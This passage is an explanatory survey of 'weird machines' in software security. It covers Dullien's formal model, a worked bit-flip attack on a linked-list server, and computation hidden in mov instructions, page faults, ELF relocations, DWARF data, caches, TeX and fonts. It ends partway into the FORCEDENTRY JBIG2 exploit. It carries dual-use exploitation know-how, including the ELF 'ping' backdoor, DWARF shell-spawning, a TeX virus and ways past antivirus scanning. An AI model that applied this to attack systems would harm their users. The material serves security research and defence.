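Whether something is a bug depends on what the program should have done, so Dullien starts with the intended finite-state machine, the bug-free machine that the developer wanted. A finite-state machine is enough because every real computer has finite memory. The developer has only a general-purpose processor, and so writes a program for it that emulates the intended machine.

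Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Both the password and the secret are nonzero 32-bit numbers. Each input is also a pair. If the password is new and there is room, the server stores the pair. If it already has the password, it prints the corresponding secret and deletes the stored pair. It answers an invalid input with 0. The intended machine has one state for each set of pairs the server might hold.

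The processor has far more states, which fall into three groups:

- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. Several processor states can represent the same one. If the program keeps its pairs in an array of 5,000 slots, it can arrange two given pairs in almost 25 million ways.
- A transitory state is a step on the way from one sane state to another. The processor must reach the intended next state whatever input arrives, and must not output anything before it gets there. For example, a program that has written a new password but not yet its secret is in a transitory state.
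- A weird state is any other state. An array with two secrets under one password is in a weird state, because the intended machine never stores the same password twice.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or a damaged copy of the program on disk can put the processor into a weird state. The program usually cannot detect this. It keeps responding to input with operations the developer wrote for sane states, and these often turn one weird state into another. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that results when the emulated transitions of the intended machine operate on weird states. The weird machine stops when the processor returns to a sane or transitory state.

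A developer sees the code and the contents of memory as the program and the input as data, but an attacker can see the input as the program and memory as the data. Each input triggers one operation, so it acts as an instruction. Nobody designed these instructions for programming, and the attacker has to work out what each one does.

Reaching a weird state is only one step of an exploit, which must also break a security property. Security properties are statements about the machine's sequences of states, inputs and outputs, and the developer's specification must include them. The attacker chooses a suitable sane state, moves the processor from there into a weird state, and sends inputs that break one of these properties.

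For the server, Dullien states the property as a game. The attacker sends some inputs, the defender stores a random password and secret, and the attacker sends more inputs. If the attacker sends n inputs in total, the chance that the server prints the secret must be at most n/2^32, which is the chance of success by guessing.

### How one flipped bit defeats a linked list

Dullien writes two programs that implement this server on a toy computer with 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each. He then lets the attacker interrupt the program once, at any point after the defender has stored the secret, and flip one chosen bit of memory. The first seven cells are off limits because they stand for the processor's registers. The attacker also cannot change the program's instructions, which are in separate memory. *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (Dullien, 2016) uses a slightly weaker attacker,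 who can flip the bit only while the server is waiting for input. Real hardware has comparable faults, such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows.

One of the programs uses linked lists for speed. Each record takes three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a pointer (the number of the cell where the next record starts). One list connects the records in use and another connects the free ones.

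Counting cells from the start of this area, suppose the attacker stores three pairs in the records at 0, 3 and 6. The defender's pair then goes into the record at 9, and the next free record is at 12. The attacker retrieves the pairs at 6 and 3 and stores two new ones, which fill the same places. Memory is still in a sane state, but the list now runs from 0 to 9, then to 3 and finally to 6. The attacker needs this order because the server must still be able to reach the defender's record after the attack has damaged the end of the list. (This is the order that Dullien's diagrams imply. His code adds new records at the front, which calls for a slightly different attack.)

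The attacker now changes the pointer in cell 5 from 6 to 7 by flipping its lowest bit, so the server will start reading the last record one cell too late.

| Cell | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pointer to 6 | Pointer to 7 |
| 6 | Attacker's password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Read as a password |
| 8 | Pointer | Read as a secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Read as a pointer |
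| 10 | Defender's secret | Defender's secret |

The attacker chose the secret in cell 7 and now sends it as a password. The server follows the list to cell 7, finds a match, prints the number in cell 8 and releases the record. To release it, the server writes the position of the first free record, 12, into cell 9, which it treats as the record's pointer. Cell 9 holds the defender's password, so that password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

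The attack takes nine inputs and succeeds practically every time, whereas a set of nine guesses would succeed about twice in a billion attempts. During the attack, the server runs only its own instructions, in an order that its code allows. Control-flow integrity, a defence that stops a program from jumping to places where its code would never send it, would therefore not detect the attack.

### Why a flat array resists

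The other program uses no pointers. It keeps its 5,000 pairs in an array and searches it from the beginning on every input, which is slower. Dullien proves that the same attacker gains almost nothing against this program. He goes through each effect a flip can have on a stored pair and shows that an attacker without the flip could have got the same output from ordinary inputs.

If the flip changes a pair whose password the attacker knows, an attacker without the flip could retrieve that pair and store the altered version instead. The altered pair has to go into the same slot, but the program always uses the first empty one. The attacker without the flip therefore fills any earlier empty slots with dummy pairs and removes them afterwards. There can be up to 4,999 of these slots, so this takes up to 9,998 extra inputs, and Dullien allows 10,000. If the flip changes the defender's password,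 it only replaces one number the attacker doesn't know with another. If only one bit of a password is 1, flipping that bit changes the password to 0, and the program treats the slot as empty, just as if the attacker had retrieved the pair.

Two kinds of flip produce a weird state. One changes a secret to 0, a value the intended machine never stores. When someone sends the password, the server prints 0 and returns to a sane state. An attacker can also get a 0 without the flip by sending an invalid input.

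The other flip makes two passwords equal. When the server next receives a request for that password, it returns whichever secret comes first in the array and deletes that pair, which again leaves it in a sane state. Without the flip, the two secrets still have different passwords, and an attacker can request them in the same order. If one of the secrets belongs to the defender, requesting it amounts to a single ordinary guess, the known password with one bit changed.

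The proof ends with an inequality that doesn't quite work as printed. Dullien assumes, for contradiction, that an attacker with the flip who sends n inputs succeeds with a probability above n/2^31, twice the chance from guessing. The imitator sends up to n + 10,000 inputs without a flip, so its probability is at most (n + 10,000)/2^32. These bounds contradict each other only if n is at least 10,000. In the last line, Dullien states that the imitator's probability is above (n + 10,000)/2^31, but his assumption provides only n/2^31.

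For shorter attacks, the argument still gives a useful bound, because the flip adds at most 10,000/2^32, or about one in 430,000, to the attacker's chance of success. An attacker who sends 100 inputs could in principle do about a hundred times better than guessing, but would still succeed in only about one of 425,000 attempts. The proof doesn't show that any attacker can do this well.

### What the proof leaves out

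Dullien assumes that the program is secure when nobody corrupts memory. He gives no proof for his lists of possible states, but he says a reader can check them against the code. The theorem covers only one bit flip, not repeated flips, changes to the registers or the program, or larger changes to memory.

Dullien also mentions slightly stronger attackers, who can write a whole byte of their choice. Such an attacker could succeed by overwriting 8 of the 32 bits in the defender's password, which would leave only 2^24 possible passwords and make guessing 256 times easier. This would break the security property while memory stayed in a sane state. Dullien's definition of exploitation requires a weird state, so it doesn't cover this attack.

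Dullien's code also differs from his description of it. In his 2016 slides, an empty slot contains two zeros, but the program in the later paper clears only the password when it releases a slot and leaves the secret in memory. If the defender has already collected a secret, an attacker could flip the lowest bit of the empty password cell, send 1 as the password and receive the old secret. This does not affect the theorem, because the defender in Dullien's game never collects the secret, but a real server would have to clear both cells.

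The program is also only 45 lines long, whereas real software is full of pointers. Dullien suspects that pointers are the main difficulty, because it is hard to guarantee that one memory cell's reference to another stays valid. He suggests that researchers find out which data structures can withstand which kinds of corruption, and how much this protection slows programs down.

The result still separates correctness from unexploitability, which are easy to confuse. A program is proved correct by showing that its own instructions never lead to a weird state, and unexploitable by showing that every weird state a given attacker can cause leads back to a sane one without doing harm. A correct program may be exploitable after a hardware fault, as the linked-list server would be even if its code had no mistakes.

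Dullien also argues that a defence against one exploitation technique may make attackers do extra work only once, because they can find another technique and reuse it against the same target. He prefers defences that detect many weird states and stop the program quickly.

### Why Turing completeness is the wrong measure

Academic papers sometimes demonstrate an attack's power by showing that it allows Turing-complete computation. Dullien calls this a misuse of the term, since a server could simulate a two-counter machine, which is Turing-complete, for its users without breaking any security property. The attack on the linked list, by contrast, takes only nine inputs and needs no loop or general computation.

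The better test is whether the attacker can violate a stated property. Someone who wants to show more can try to violate every possible property, and universal computation can help with this. A program that can compute anything can put the machine into whatever state the attacker wants if it can also read and write any part of memory, but not if it is confined to two counters.

Some practitioners still connect the two ideas. Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018) describes weird machines as "partially Turing-complete" pieces of code, an expression with no standard definition. Its example is a short, loop-free function that checks whether a list item already has a successor, stores one if it doesn't, and returns the result. The compiled code accepts almost any address in place of a list item, so an attacker can use the function to read or fill memory elsewhere, though this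 isn't universal computation.

The same article describes weird machines more practically using Hoare triples, which state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. A weird machine can arise where the compiled code runs under looser conditions than its author intended. The article's remedy is to check both arguments and stop the program if either has the wrong type.

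### Weird machines that pass a proof check

A formal proof may also permit more behaviour than its readers expect. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier of an untrusted program sends it with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. This works like a verifier, except that the supplier does the hard part, which is constructing the proof.

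Vanegue (2014) points out in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* that such a proof establishes conditions at certain points in a program, but not that the program does nothing else between them. Suppose the proof shows only that a register contains 7 at the end of a routine. A sound checker can accept both a program that simply loads 7 and one that first performs an unrelated computation in spare registers. Vanegue calls this "program proof aliasing".

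Vanegue describes the extra behaviour by adding blocks to the control-flow graph, a map of a program's blocks of instructions and the possible jumps between them. Each new block contains only some of the instructions of an original block, in their original order. A program can run part of a block if execution starts in the middle, if an error interrupts it, or if the processor skips instructions whose conditions aren't met. The result is a weird state if the partial run leaves conditions that differ from those the full block would have established. An attacker tries to move through weird states that are successively closer to a desired final state, such as one with a chosen address in the register that selects the next instruction.

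Vanegue's weird machine consists of this untrusted control flow and its instructions. His definition covers unintended computation in a program that has passed a formal check, even if every condition in the proof still holds. Dullien's definition of exploitation would cover that computation only if it violated a security property. The breadth of Vanegue's definition is also a weakness, because the extra computation may be harmless, and he acknowledges that proof-carrying code was never meant to exclude it.

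In Vanegue's ideal system, each proof would fit exactly one program, perhaps allowing for different register names. Two programs that behave identically would then need different proofs, so even a harmless optimization would invalidate the existing proof. He suggested a possible compromise based on linear logic, in which a proof must account for each use of a resource. Vanegue did not build such a system, and wrote that a complete definition of weird machines was still missing. Dullien's later definition borrows Vanegue's idea of a game between two transducers, one for the attacker and one for the target.

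### Exploits as failures of compilation

Dullien's intended machine often exists only in the developer's head. Paykin and colleagues replace it with the source program and the rules of its language, which people can inspect. A compiler translates this program into a target language, and an exploit makes the translated program do something the source program could never do.

Call the vulnerable program V and its compiled version V↓. An attacker's surrounding code or input, A, interacts with V↓. A is an exploit if no surrounding source code C satisfies

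```
B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓])
```

where B gives the behaviour of a complete program and the arrow links a source behaviour to its counterpart in the target language. The weird machine of V is the set of all behaviours that its exploits produce.

SQL injection fits this definition. In the source language, a program reads a whole number and asks a database for the user with that number. The compiled version builds the query by appending the input text to a string. If the text is `0 OR true`, the database returns the whole table of users, which no whole number could make it do in the source language.

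This definition also covers leaks through timing. A password checker might compare a guess with the password letter by letter and stop at the first difference. An attacker who can time the check learns how many leading letters were right. An eight-letter password in lower case has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who knows the length and uses timing needs at most 208 guesses. The source language doesn't represent time, so no source program can exploit the difference. Dullien's security properties concern states, inputs and outputs, and would not cover this attack unless the specification counted time as an output.

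Paykin and colleagues prove that a compiler allows no exploits exactly when it preserves every property of the source program's behaviour that holds regardless of the surrounding code. This includes properties of all possible runs taken together, which are needed to cover the timing attack. They also examine chains of compilers, where an exploit of one stage may disappear if, for instance, a later stage turns every program into the same output. The exploit carries over if the other stage handles the program correctly and behaviours correspond reliably from stage to stage.

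The weakness of this approach is that it treats the source program as secure. If a developer forgets to check a password, the compiled program reproduces the mistake, so there is no exploit under the definition. Dullien's intended machine would reveal the error. Paykin and colleagues give a subtler case, a login function that contains the fixed password "weird". An attacker can make the function print the password by overfilling a neighbouring field. Their main definition does not count this as an exploit, because a source program whose author knew the password could print the same text.

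Paykin and colleagues consider a stricter definition that would catch this attack, but it also flags some harmless programs. Their main definition can also be too broad, because it counts a program as exploited if it merely runs out of memory when the source language has unlimited memory and the target does not. They also claim that Dullien's framework counts harmless uses of undefined behaviour in C (operations whose result the language does not specify) as exploits. Such an operation may well lead to a weird state, but under Dullien's definition it is an exploit only if it breaks a security property.

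Later formal work appears to be sparse. In July 2026 Dartmouth College's page on weird machines still described Dullien's 2017 paper as the most notable recent development. That is weak evidence, because the newest works on the page date from 2019 and it doesn't list Paykin and colleagues. One of the 2019 works is a mathematical model of Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that execute instructions before determining whether they are needed. The page's editors consider the model directly comparable with the weird-machine approach. Trail of Bits reported in 2018 that no tool could yet find weird machines automatically in large programs such as browsers, where analysts seldom have a precise specification of what each function should accept.

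## Computing with mov instructions, page faults and loader metadata

Some of the best-known weird machines, in the loose sense, are in the parts of a computer that run ordinary programs: the instruction set, memory-error handling, and the software that prepares a program to start. They matter to anyone who judges a program's safety by its instructions.

### One instruction

On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, the instruction `mov` copies a value between a register and memory or puts a constant into a register. It cannot compare two values or choose between two actions. Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete* (2013) nevertheless shows how to simulate any Turing machine with `mov` and a single jump. Dolan doesn't let the program use `mov` to write other instructions into memory just ahead of itself, an easy way around the restriction that he considers cheating.

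His comparison treats the two values as addresses. Suppose registers R1 and R2 each contain the address of a memory cell whose contents don't matter. Square brackets mean the cell at that address:

```
mov [R1], 0
mov [R2], 1
mov R3, [R1]
```

| Step | R1 = 100, R2 = 100 | R1 = 100, R2 = 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Write 0 through R1 | Cell 100 holds 0 | Cell 100 holds 0 |
| Write 1 through R2 | Cell 100 now holds 1 | Cell 102 holds 1, cell 100 still holds 0 |
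| Read through R1 | R3 = 1, so the values are equal | R3 = 0, so they differ |

The program can then use the result to choose between two values. It writes them side by side at a spare address N and reads from N + R3, which gives the first value if R3 is 0 and the second if it is 1. N is always even, so adding R3 can change only the last bit of the address.

Dolan represents each state of the Turing machine as a list of transitions. Each transition gives the symbol that triggers it, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the list for the next state. Two stacks hold the tape cells to the left and right of the head, and a register points to the current cell. The program repeats the same instructions, and each pass tests one transition:

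1. It compares the current symbol with the transition's trigger, which gives M = 1 for a match and M = 0 otherwise.
2. It uses M to select the new symbol or the old one, and writes that to the current cell.
3. It pushes the current cell onto one stack and pops a cell from the other, which moves the head. If M is 0, it pops the cell it has just pushed, so the head stays put.
4. It uses M to select the next transition to test, either the first one for the new state or the next one for the current state.

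Suppose the current state has a transition for 0 followed by one for 1, and the head is on a 1. On the first pass M is 0, so the program writes the 1 back, leaves the head where it was and moves on to the second transition. On the second pass M is 1, and the machine takes its step. When no transitions are left, the program reads from the invalid address 0, and the resulting error stops it.

A finite sequence of `mov` instructions always ends, so the program needs one `jmp` instruction to return to the start. The code is the same for every Turing machine and every tape. As in C, the size of an address limits the memory on a real processor.

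### A compiler that emits mov

*The M/o/Vfuscator* (Domas, 2015) adapts this method to ordinary programs. Dolan's comparison overwrites the cells that the values point to, so using the plain number 3 as a value could overwrite something important at address 3. Domas therefore limits numbers to one byte and reserves an array of 256 bytes for comparisons. To compare two numbers, the program writes 0 at the first number's place in the array, writes 4 at the second's, and then reads the first place. Comparing 3 with 3 gives 4, because the second write replaces the first, while comparing 2 with 3 gives 0. He uses 4 instead of 1 because the result selects between pointers that are four bytes apart.

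The program has no branches, so every instruction runs on every pass. To carry out "if X equals Y, set X to 100", the program always writes 100, but the result of the comparison determines whether it goes into X or into a dummy variable. To jump, the program stores the target address and switches every operation to dummy data until it reaches that address. In Domas's example of a jump back from address 0x1020 to 0x100c, the program runs on to the end, starts again at 0x1000, and switches back to real data at 0x100c. Arithmetic uses tables, so to add one to 7, the program reads entry 7, which holds 8.

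This left two other instructions in the loop, the final jump and the one that calls Linux for input or output. To replace the jump, Domas registers the start of the loop as the program's handler for illegal instructions, then ends the loop with an illegal `mov`. The processor raises an error, and the operating system returns the program to the start of the loop. To replace the other instruction, he proposes mapping the input and output streams into the program's memory, where `mov` can reach them. The loop then contains only `mov` instructions, although the operating system makes the jump and an ordinary function call sets up the handler beforehand.

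The 2015 version compiled Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. Its successor, Domas's *M/o/Vfuscator2*, compiles C. Hackaday's *One Instruction To Rule Them All* (2021) notes that this compiler still uses a jump to call external functions and a floating-point instruction. Users can avoid both by recompiling the libraries and adding an emulator for floating-point arithmetic. A commenter on the article objected that `mov` is really a family of instructions. Dolan similarly concedes that the three forms he uses are separate instructions on PowerPC processors.

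Neither Dolan's simulator nor the compiled code enters a weird state, because the processor does what its manual specifies at every step, including the error at the end of the loop. Universality alone is therefore not a weakness here. A filter that permits only `mov` doesn't restrict what a program can compute. It may still limit the program's effects, because a `mov` program without system calls or memory-mapped input and output can only change its own memory. A defender gains more by controlling which addresses and system calls a program can reach than by shortening the list of permitted instructions.

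Analysts usually start by finding a program's branches and loops, but every mov-only program has the same single loop. *The M/o/Vfuscator* was meant to frustrate this kind of analysis. However, *Combating Control Flow Linearization* presents a method for recovering the original structure of programs that have been flattened into one sequence, and concludes that such flattening is far from perfect.

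### Page faults as a computer

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables in memory. If the tables contain no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault and looks up the response in another table. Normally it jumps to an operating system routine. On 32-bit x86, however, the table entry can specify a task switch, in which the processor saves its registers in the current task's block of memory and loads those of another task. The processor then pushes an error code onto the new task's stack, which lowers the stack pointer by 4. If the push fails, the processor raises a double fault, which has its own table entry. Another failure at that point resets the machine.

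Bangert, Bratus and colleagues (2013) built a computer from these steps in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*. Its one operation, `movdbz`, takes a number from a source cell, subtracts 1, puts the result in a destination cell and continues with instruction A. If the number is already 0, it puts 0 in the destination and continues with instruction B.

The stack pointer does the subtraction. As kristerw (2015) explains in *Instruction-less computation*, it contains the number multiplied by four. For a source cell that represents 3, the processor goes through these steps:

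1. A page fault causes a task switch, and the processor loads the stack pointer from the source cell, which contains 12.
2. The processor pushes an error code, which lowers the pointer to 8.
3. It tries to fetch the first instruction of the fault handler. The handler's address is invalid, so this causes another page fault.
4. Before switching to the task for instruction A, the processor saves its registers. The page tables for the current task send the saved pointer to the destination cell, which now contains 8 and so represents 2.

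If the source cell contains 0, the processor has no usable memory below the pointer, so the push fails. The resulting double fault switches to the task for instruction B.

No instruction completes during this process, because the processor never fetches one. But the project's code page, *Computing with traps*, explains that ordinary code has to prepare the tables first. That code must run with operating system privileges. The computation can also return to ordinary code by giving a fault handler a valid address. Bangert and colleagues used this in a demonstration of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The demonstration computes each generation with 31 `movdbz` operations per cell and displays it with ordinary instructions.

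To prevent endless task switching, Intel's processor sets a "busy" bit when it enters a task and will not enter a task already marked busy. However, this bit is in memory that a task switch can write to. Bangert and colleagues arrange the page tables so that when the processor saves two of its registers, they overwrite the bit and clear it. This trick provides only 16 slots for tasks, and two consecutive operations can't use the same slot. The compiler therefore assigns slots by solving a graph-colouring problem with 16 colours, inserting harmless extra operations where necessary.

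The claim that this machine is Turing-complete needs qualifying, because each program is a finite machine. Bangert and colleagues support the claim by constructing a subtract-and-branch operation already known to be universal, but their cells hold only 10 bits, and each program uses a fixed set of cells. Larger cells alone wouldn't help, because `movdbz` can only lower a number or write 0, so no cell can hold a number larger than the largest one in the initial tables. A longer tape needs new tables, and reaching arbitrary memory would require another operation, which they suggest but did not build.

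"The Page-Fault Weird Machine" describes its result as neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. All the table entries are well formed and use documented features, so the machine never enters a weird state in the strict sense. The result undermines the assumption that a record of executed instructions captures all computation, because such a record would contain only the code that set up the tables. Emulators weren't a reliable alternative in 2013, since none that the researchers tried reproduced all the hardware behaviour the machine depends on. A defender would have to protect the tables themselves and restrict who can change them. The construction works only in 32-bit mode, though 64-bit processors of the time could still switch to it.

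### Programs in relocation entries

The page-fault machine needs control of the operating system, but an ordinary program file can already contain data that other software executes. Linux programs and libraries use the Executable and Linkable Format (ELF). Since a library may be loaded at a different address each time, an ELF file includes relocation entries, which specify the memory locations the loader must correct and how to correct them. The loader processes these entries before the program's first instruction runs.

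In *“Weird Machines” in ELF*, Shapiro, Bratus and Smith (2013) turned these relocation entries into a programming language. Their tool, Cobbler, uses three of the 37 types in the specification for 64-bit x86. One type tells the loader to write a constant to an address, and another tells it to copy bytes from elsewhere in memory. The third tells it to add a constant to a value stored in the file's symbol table and write the sum to a chosen address.

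Loops are harder because the loader normally reads its list of relocation entries once, from beginning to end. But these entries can write to any writable memory, including the loader's own working data. The loader keeps the program and its libraries in a linked list and processes each file's relocation table in turn. Cobbler's entries change this list so that the next file after the program is the program again, and change the recorded position of the program's table to the place where execution should continue. Another entry then sets the variable that marks the end of the current table to 0. This makes the loader stop processing the current table and move to the next file in the list, which is the same program, where it continues from the new position.

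A conditional jump uses a special kind of symbol. If a certain field of the symbol is nonzero, the loader calls the function at the symbol's address and uses the result. Otherwise, it uses the address itself. Cobbler copies the value to be tested into this field, chooses a function that always returns 0, and has the loader write the outcome into the end marker. A nonzero value therefore sets the end marker to 0, which ends the table early and causes a jump, while a zero value sets it to a large address, so the loader continues with the next entry.

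With these operations, Cobbler can compile every Brainfuck command except those for input and output. But Shapiro and colleagues needed much less to build a backdoor into `ping`, a program that tests network connections. The version they used started with administrator privileges and soon gave them up by calling the function `setuid`. It also compared one optional argument with the word "echo". Nine relocation entries and one symbol replaced `setuid` with a harmless function and the comparison with a function that runs another program. Anyone who supplied the name of a program in that argument could run it as administrator. The machine code of `ping` was unchanged, and the program still worked normally without the argument.

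This attack requires permission to modify the file, and someone with that permission could usually change the code instead. But fewer checks cover the metadata. Shapiro and colleagues describe `signelf`, a tool that signs certain sections of an ELF file but not the data the loader uses to find them. They also point out that antivirus companies had long relied on recognizing code. Inspecting only the code would miss the change to `ping`, while a signature over the whole file would reveal it unless the signer had made the change.

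Every entry in a Cobbler program is well formed, and Shapiro and colleagues use "weird machine" in the loose sense. Under the strict definition, writing a constant does not put the loader in a weird state, because relocation entries are meant for that. Cobbler's jumps plausibly do, because they use a list of loaded files in which the program comes after itself, and such a list has no meaning in the loader's design. The `ping` backdoor uses no jumps but is much more dangerous than a Brainfuck program that only computes.

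### Programs in exception tables

Oakley and Bratus found a more direct case, in which the data was already a form of bytecode. When a C++ program throws an exception, the software must leave one function after another, restoring the registers each time, until it finds code that handles the problem. A complete table of how to restore the registers at every instruction would be larger than the program, so compilers store a compressed version in a format called DWARF, originally designed for debuggers. A standard library that accompanies the program interprets DWARF expressions, which can do arithmetic, read memory and registers, and branch on a condition.

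In *Exploiting the hard-working DWARF* (2011), Oakley and Bratus changed only the exception data of a small program that threw an exception when it received unexpected input. A DWARF program of less than 200 bytes searched the loaded libraries for a function that starts other programs. Further DWARF expressions set the registers, and when an exception occurred, the modified program opened a command shell. The attack required no bug in the original program, but like the ELF backdoor, it required control of the file. An attacker could also use a memory bug to insert the DWARF data while the program was running.

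Oakley and Bratus infer Turing completeness from arithmetic and conditional branches. But the interpreter in the version of the GCC compiler they tested allows only 64 words on its stack, and expressions can't write to memory. The interpreter is therefore a finite machine, however much memory the computer has. The standard specifies neither a maximum stack size nor a format for the items on the stack, so the claim is easier to defend for the standard than for GCC. The 64-word limit made little practical difference, because the search through the libraries needs fewer than 20 words.

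Address randomization, which loads libraries at unpredictable positions, did not stop either the ELF or the DWARF attack, because both can look up the actual positions. Oakley and Bratus report that the antivirus program F-Prot recognized known malware when they put it in a program's code section, but not when they put the same bytes in the exception data. Scanning every section would catch that copy, but to learn what a new DWARF program does, an analyst would have to interpret its expressions as code.

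### Caches and speculation

A processor also has internal state that isn't visible in its registers or memory contents. It keeps recently used data in a cache so that reading it again is faster. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) models this by adding a list of cached addresses to the processor's ordinary state and counting an extra step for reading any address that isn't on the list. A program cannot read the list directly, but it can infer whether an address is cached by timing a read. It can therefore represent a 1 by a cached address and a 0 by an uncached one.

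A program can compute with these bits using speculative execution, the feature that the Spectre attacks exploit. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that when a processor runs instructions early based on a wrong guess, it restores its registers afterward, but the cache keeps any data those instructions fetched. To compute the AND of two bits, a program makes the processor guess wrongly and start a chain of reads that needs the data at both input addresses before it can read from an output address. If both inputs are in the cache, the processor starts the output read before it detects the wrong guess, and the output address enters the cache. If either input is missing, the processor abandons the chain before that read, and the output stays 0.

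Evtyushkin and colleagues introduced the term "microarchitectural weird machine" for such constructions in *Computing with Time* (2021). They computed the SHA-1 hash function this way and hid malware that decrypted itself only after receiving a trigger. The gates sometimes give the wrong answer because results depend on timing and because other activity can disturb the cache. In *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality* (2024), Wang and colleagues presented a compiler for these machines and a design they report to be one to two orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. They used it to decrypt a packed program.

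The registers and memory remain correct throughout, so under the strict definition the processor stays in states that its design allows. Unlike the page-fault machine, this one also executes ordinary instructions, which an analyst can see. But the processor never officially executes the instructions that connect the inputs to the output. A debugger or emulator that tracks only registers and memory will not show the computation, and an emulator without a realistic cache will probably produce a different result. Defenders can still watch what the program does with its result, because it has to return to ordinary instructions before it can open a file or send a message.

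## Programs inside PDF files, images and fonts

PDF files, pictures and fonts can all make a computer run something like a program. Some contain code in a language the format's designers included on purpose. Others contain only rules for displaying text, which together can do more than the designers intended. In the most serious cases, an attacker corrupts memory so that ordinary drawing commands operate on data they should never reach. Defences against memory corruption do not affect code written in a built-in language.

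### What PDF kept from PostScript

PostScript, which Adobe created in 1982 to describe printed pages, is Turing-complete by design. A PostScript file can define procedures, repeat them and test conditions. A printer has to run the file as a program to render a page, and the program may never finish.

PDF, which Adobe released in 1993, keeps PostScript's way of drawing, with paths, fills, colours and text placed at coordinates, but drops the programming. Each page is a list of drawing commands without variables, conditions or loops, so a viewer can go straight to page 50, and the list always ends. PDF keeps a fragment of the language for small formulas, such as those that convert colours. These formulas can do arithmetic and choose between two branches, but they can't repeat anything, so they always finish.

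A PDF can still reach several interpreters because it can contain fonts with their own bytecode, images in several compression formats, and JavaScript, which Adobe added for interactive forms. *Are Text-Only Data Formats Safe?* (Checkoway, Shacham and Rescorla) cites a report that malicious PDFs accounted for about 80% of exploits in the last quarter of 2009. According to Beer and Groß (2021), JavaScript made such exploits much easier to build because a script can do whatever calculations the attack needs. Apple's PDF software apparently ignores JavaScript, but it still has to decode the fonts and images.

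### TeX and the power to write files

TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting system for mathematics, is a Turing-complete macro language whose macros can read and write files. A TeX document can therefore carry a virus even though it is plain text, which many people assume is safe. Checkoway and colleagues built a TeX virus of about two dozen lines. When someone compiled an infected document on Windows XP with MiKTeX, a popular TeX distribution, TeX wrote a script into the folder of programs that start at login. At the next login, the script copied the virus into the user's other documents. Most Unix versions of TeX would have blocked the writing of the script, because they write only to the current directory and the folders below it.

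The virus used no bug in TeX and hardly any computation. It needed only TeX's ability to write files.

Checkoway and colleagues also attacked websites that compile TeX for visitors, and could read or write files on most of them. Many of these sites filtered out dangerous commands, but the filters were largely ineffective. A TeX document can assemble a command's name from pieces, or change which character marks the start of a command, so a filter can't always tell which commands a document contains without running it. Checkoway and colleagues recommend that operators use the operating system to isolate TeX rather than try to restrict the language.

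### Programs in fonts

Modern fonts store letters as outlines that software can draw at any size. In Adobe's Type 1 format, introduced in 1984, each outline is a small program called a charstring, with instructions such as "move here" and "draw a curve to there". The interpreter keeps numbers on a stack of up to 24 entries. The later version of charstrings used in OpenType, which Microsoft and Adobe developed to replace Type 1 and TrueType, allows 48 stack entries and adds a separate array of 32 cells.

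Apple's 1991 TrueType format stores outlines as plain data but uses programs for hinting, which shifts points of the outline so that letters look even on a coarse pixel grid. Suiche explains in *Researching Triangulation* that a font can have one program that sets it up, another that runs whenever the text size changes, and separate instructions for individual glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters).

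Jurczyk (2015) calls the interpreters for both formats Turing-complete. TrueType's hinting language has jumps, loops and functions, so it is Turing-complete in the usual sense, which ignores memory limits. The claim is harder to defend for charstrings. In the OpenType version, the specification itself limits them to 48 stack entries and 32 cells. It also has no backward jumps and allows only ten levels of nested subroutine calls, so a charstring that follows the specification always stops.

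### Rules for joining letters

A font also needs rules for choosing glyphs, because in scripts such as Arabic a letter's shape depends on its neighbours. OpenType handles this with substitution rules. Under Microsoft's specification, a rule can match a sequence of glyphs together with the glyphs before and after it, then apply other rules at chosen positions within the match. If a rule applies itself one position further along, it can work through a whole string.

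Font designers have used these rules for more than joining letters. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists one font that contains an adventure game and another that guesses which of two incompatible encodings a piece of Burmese text uses.

Whether a rule may call itself depends on the shaping engine, the software that turns characters into positioned glyphs. In the mailing-list thread *HB_CLOSURE_MAX_STAGES*, a programmer who found the specification unclear asked whether contextual rules could recurse. Esfahbod (2018), the main developer of the HarfBuzz engine, replied that they could. He gave HarfBuzz's limit as 6 nested levels and mentioned an Urdu font that relies heavily on nesting. At that limit, a rule that calls itself once per glyph can handle strings of at most seven glyphs.

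HarfBuzz has since raised its recursion limit to 64. It also counts operations and normally stops after 4,096 per character of input, or 65,536 for short strings. Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems, adopted a limit of 6 in 2020, and the font library skrifa uses the same limit as HarfBuzz. In 2019, Apple's Core Text also had a fixed limit, and Microsoft's DirectWrite did not support this kind of recursion.

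The catalogue therefore lists fonts as only possibly Turing-complete. The substitution rules might be universal without the limits, but in these engines every run ends. If the limits are too low, some legitimate fonts will display incorrectly.

### FORCEDENTRY

The best-known computer built from an image format is part of FORCEDENTRY, an exploit from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking tools to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, captured the exploit in 2021 after someone had used it against a Saudi activist's iPhone. The victim did not have to click on anything. Beer and Groß analysed it for Project Zero, Google's security research team.

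An iPhone processed any file it received with a name ending in .gif before showing the message, so that the animation would repeat forever. Apple's image library ignored the file name and guessed the format from the contents. This exposed the code for reading more than 20 image formats to anyone who could send a message. The attackers sent a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans.

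JBIG2 saves space by storing one picture of each letter and drawing it wherever a similar letter occurs. Because printed copies of a letter differ slightly, the file can also store corrections. The decoder combines a correction with the pixels already on the page using one of the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. XOR, for instance, flips the pixels where the correction has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

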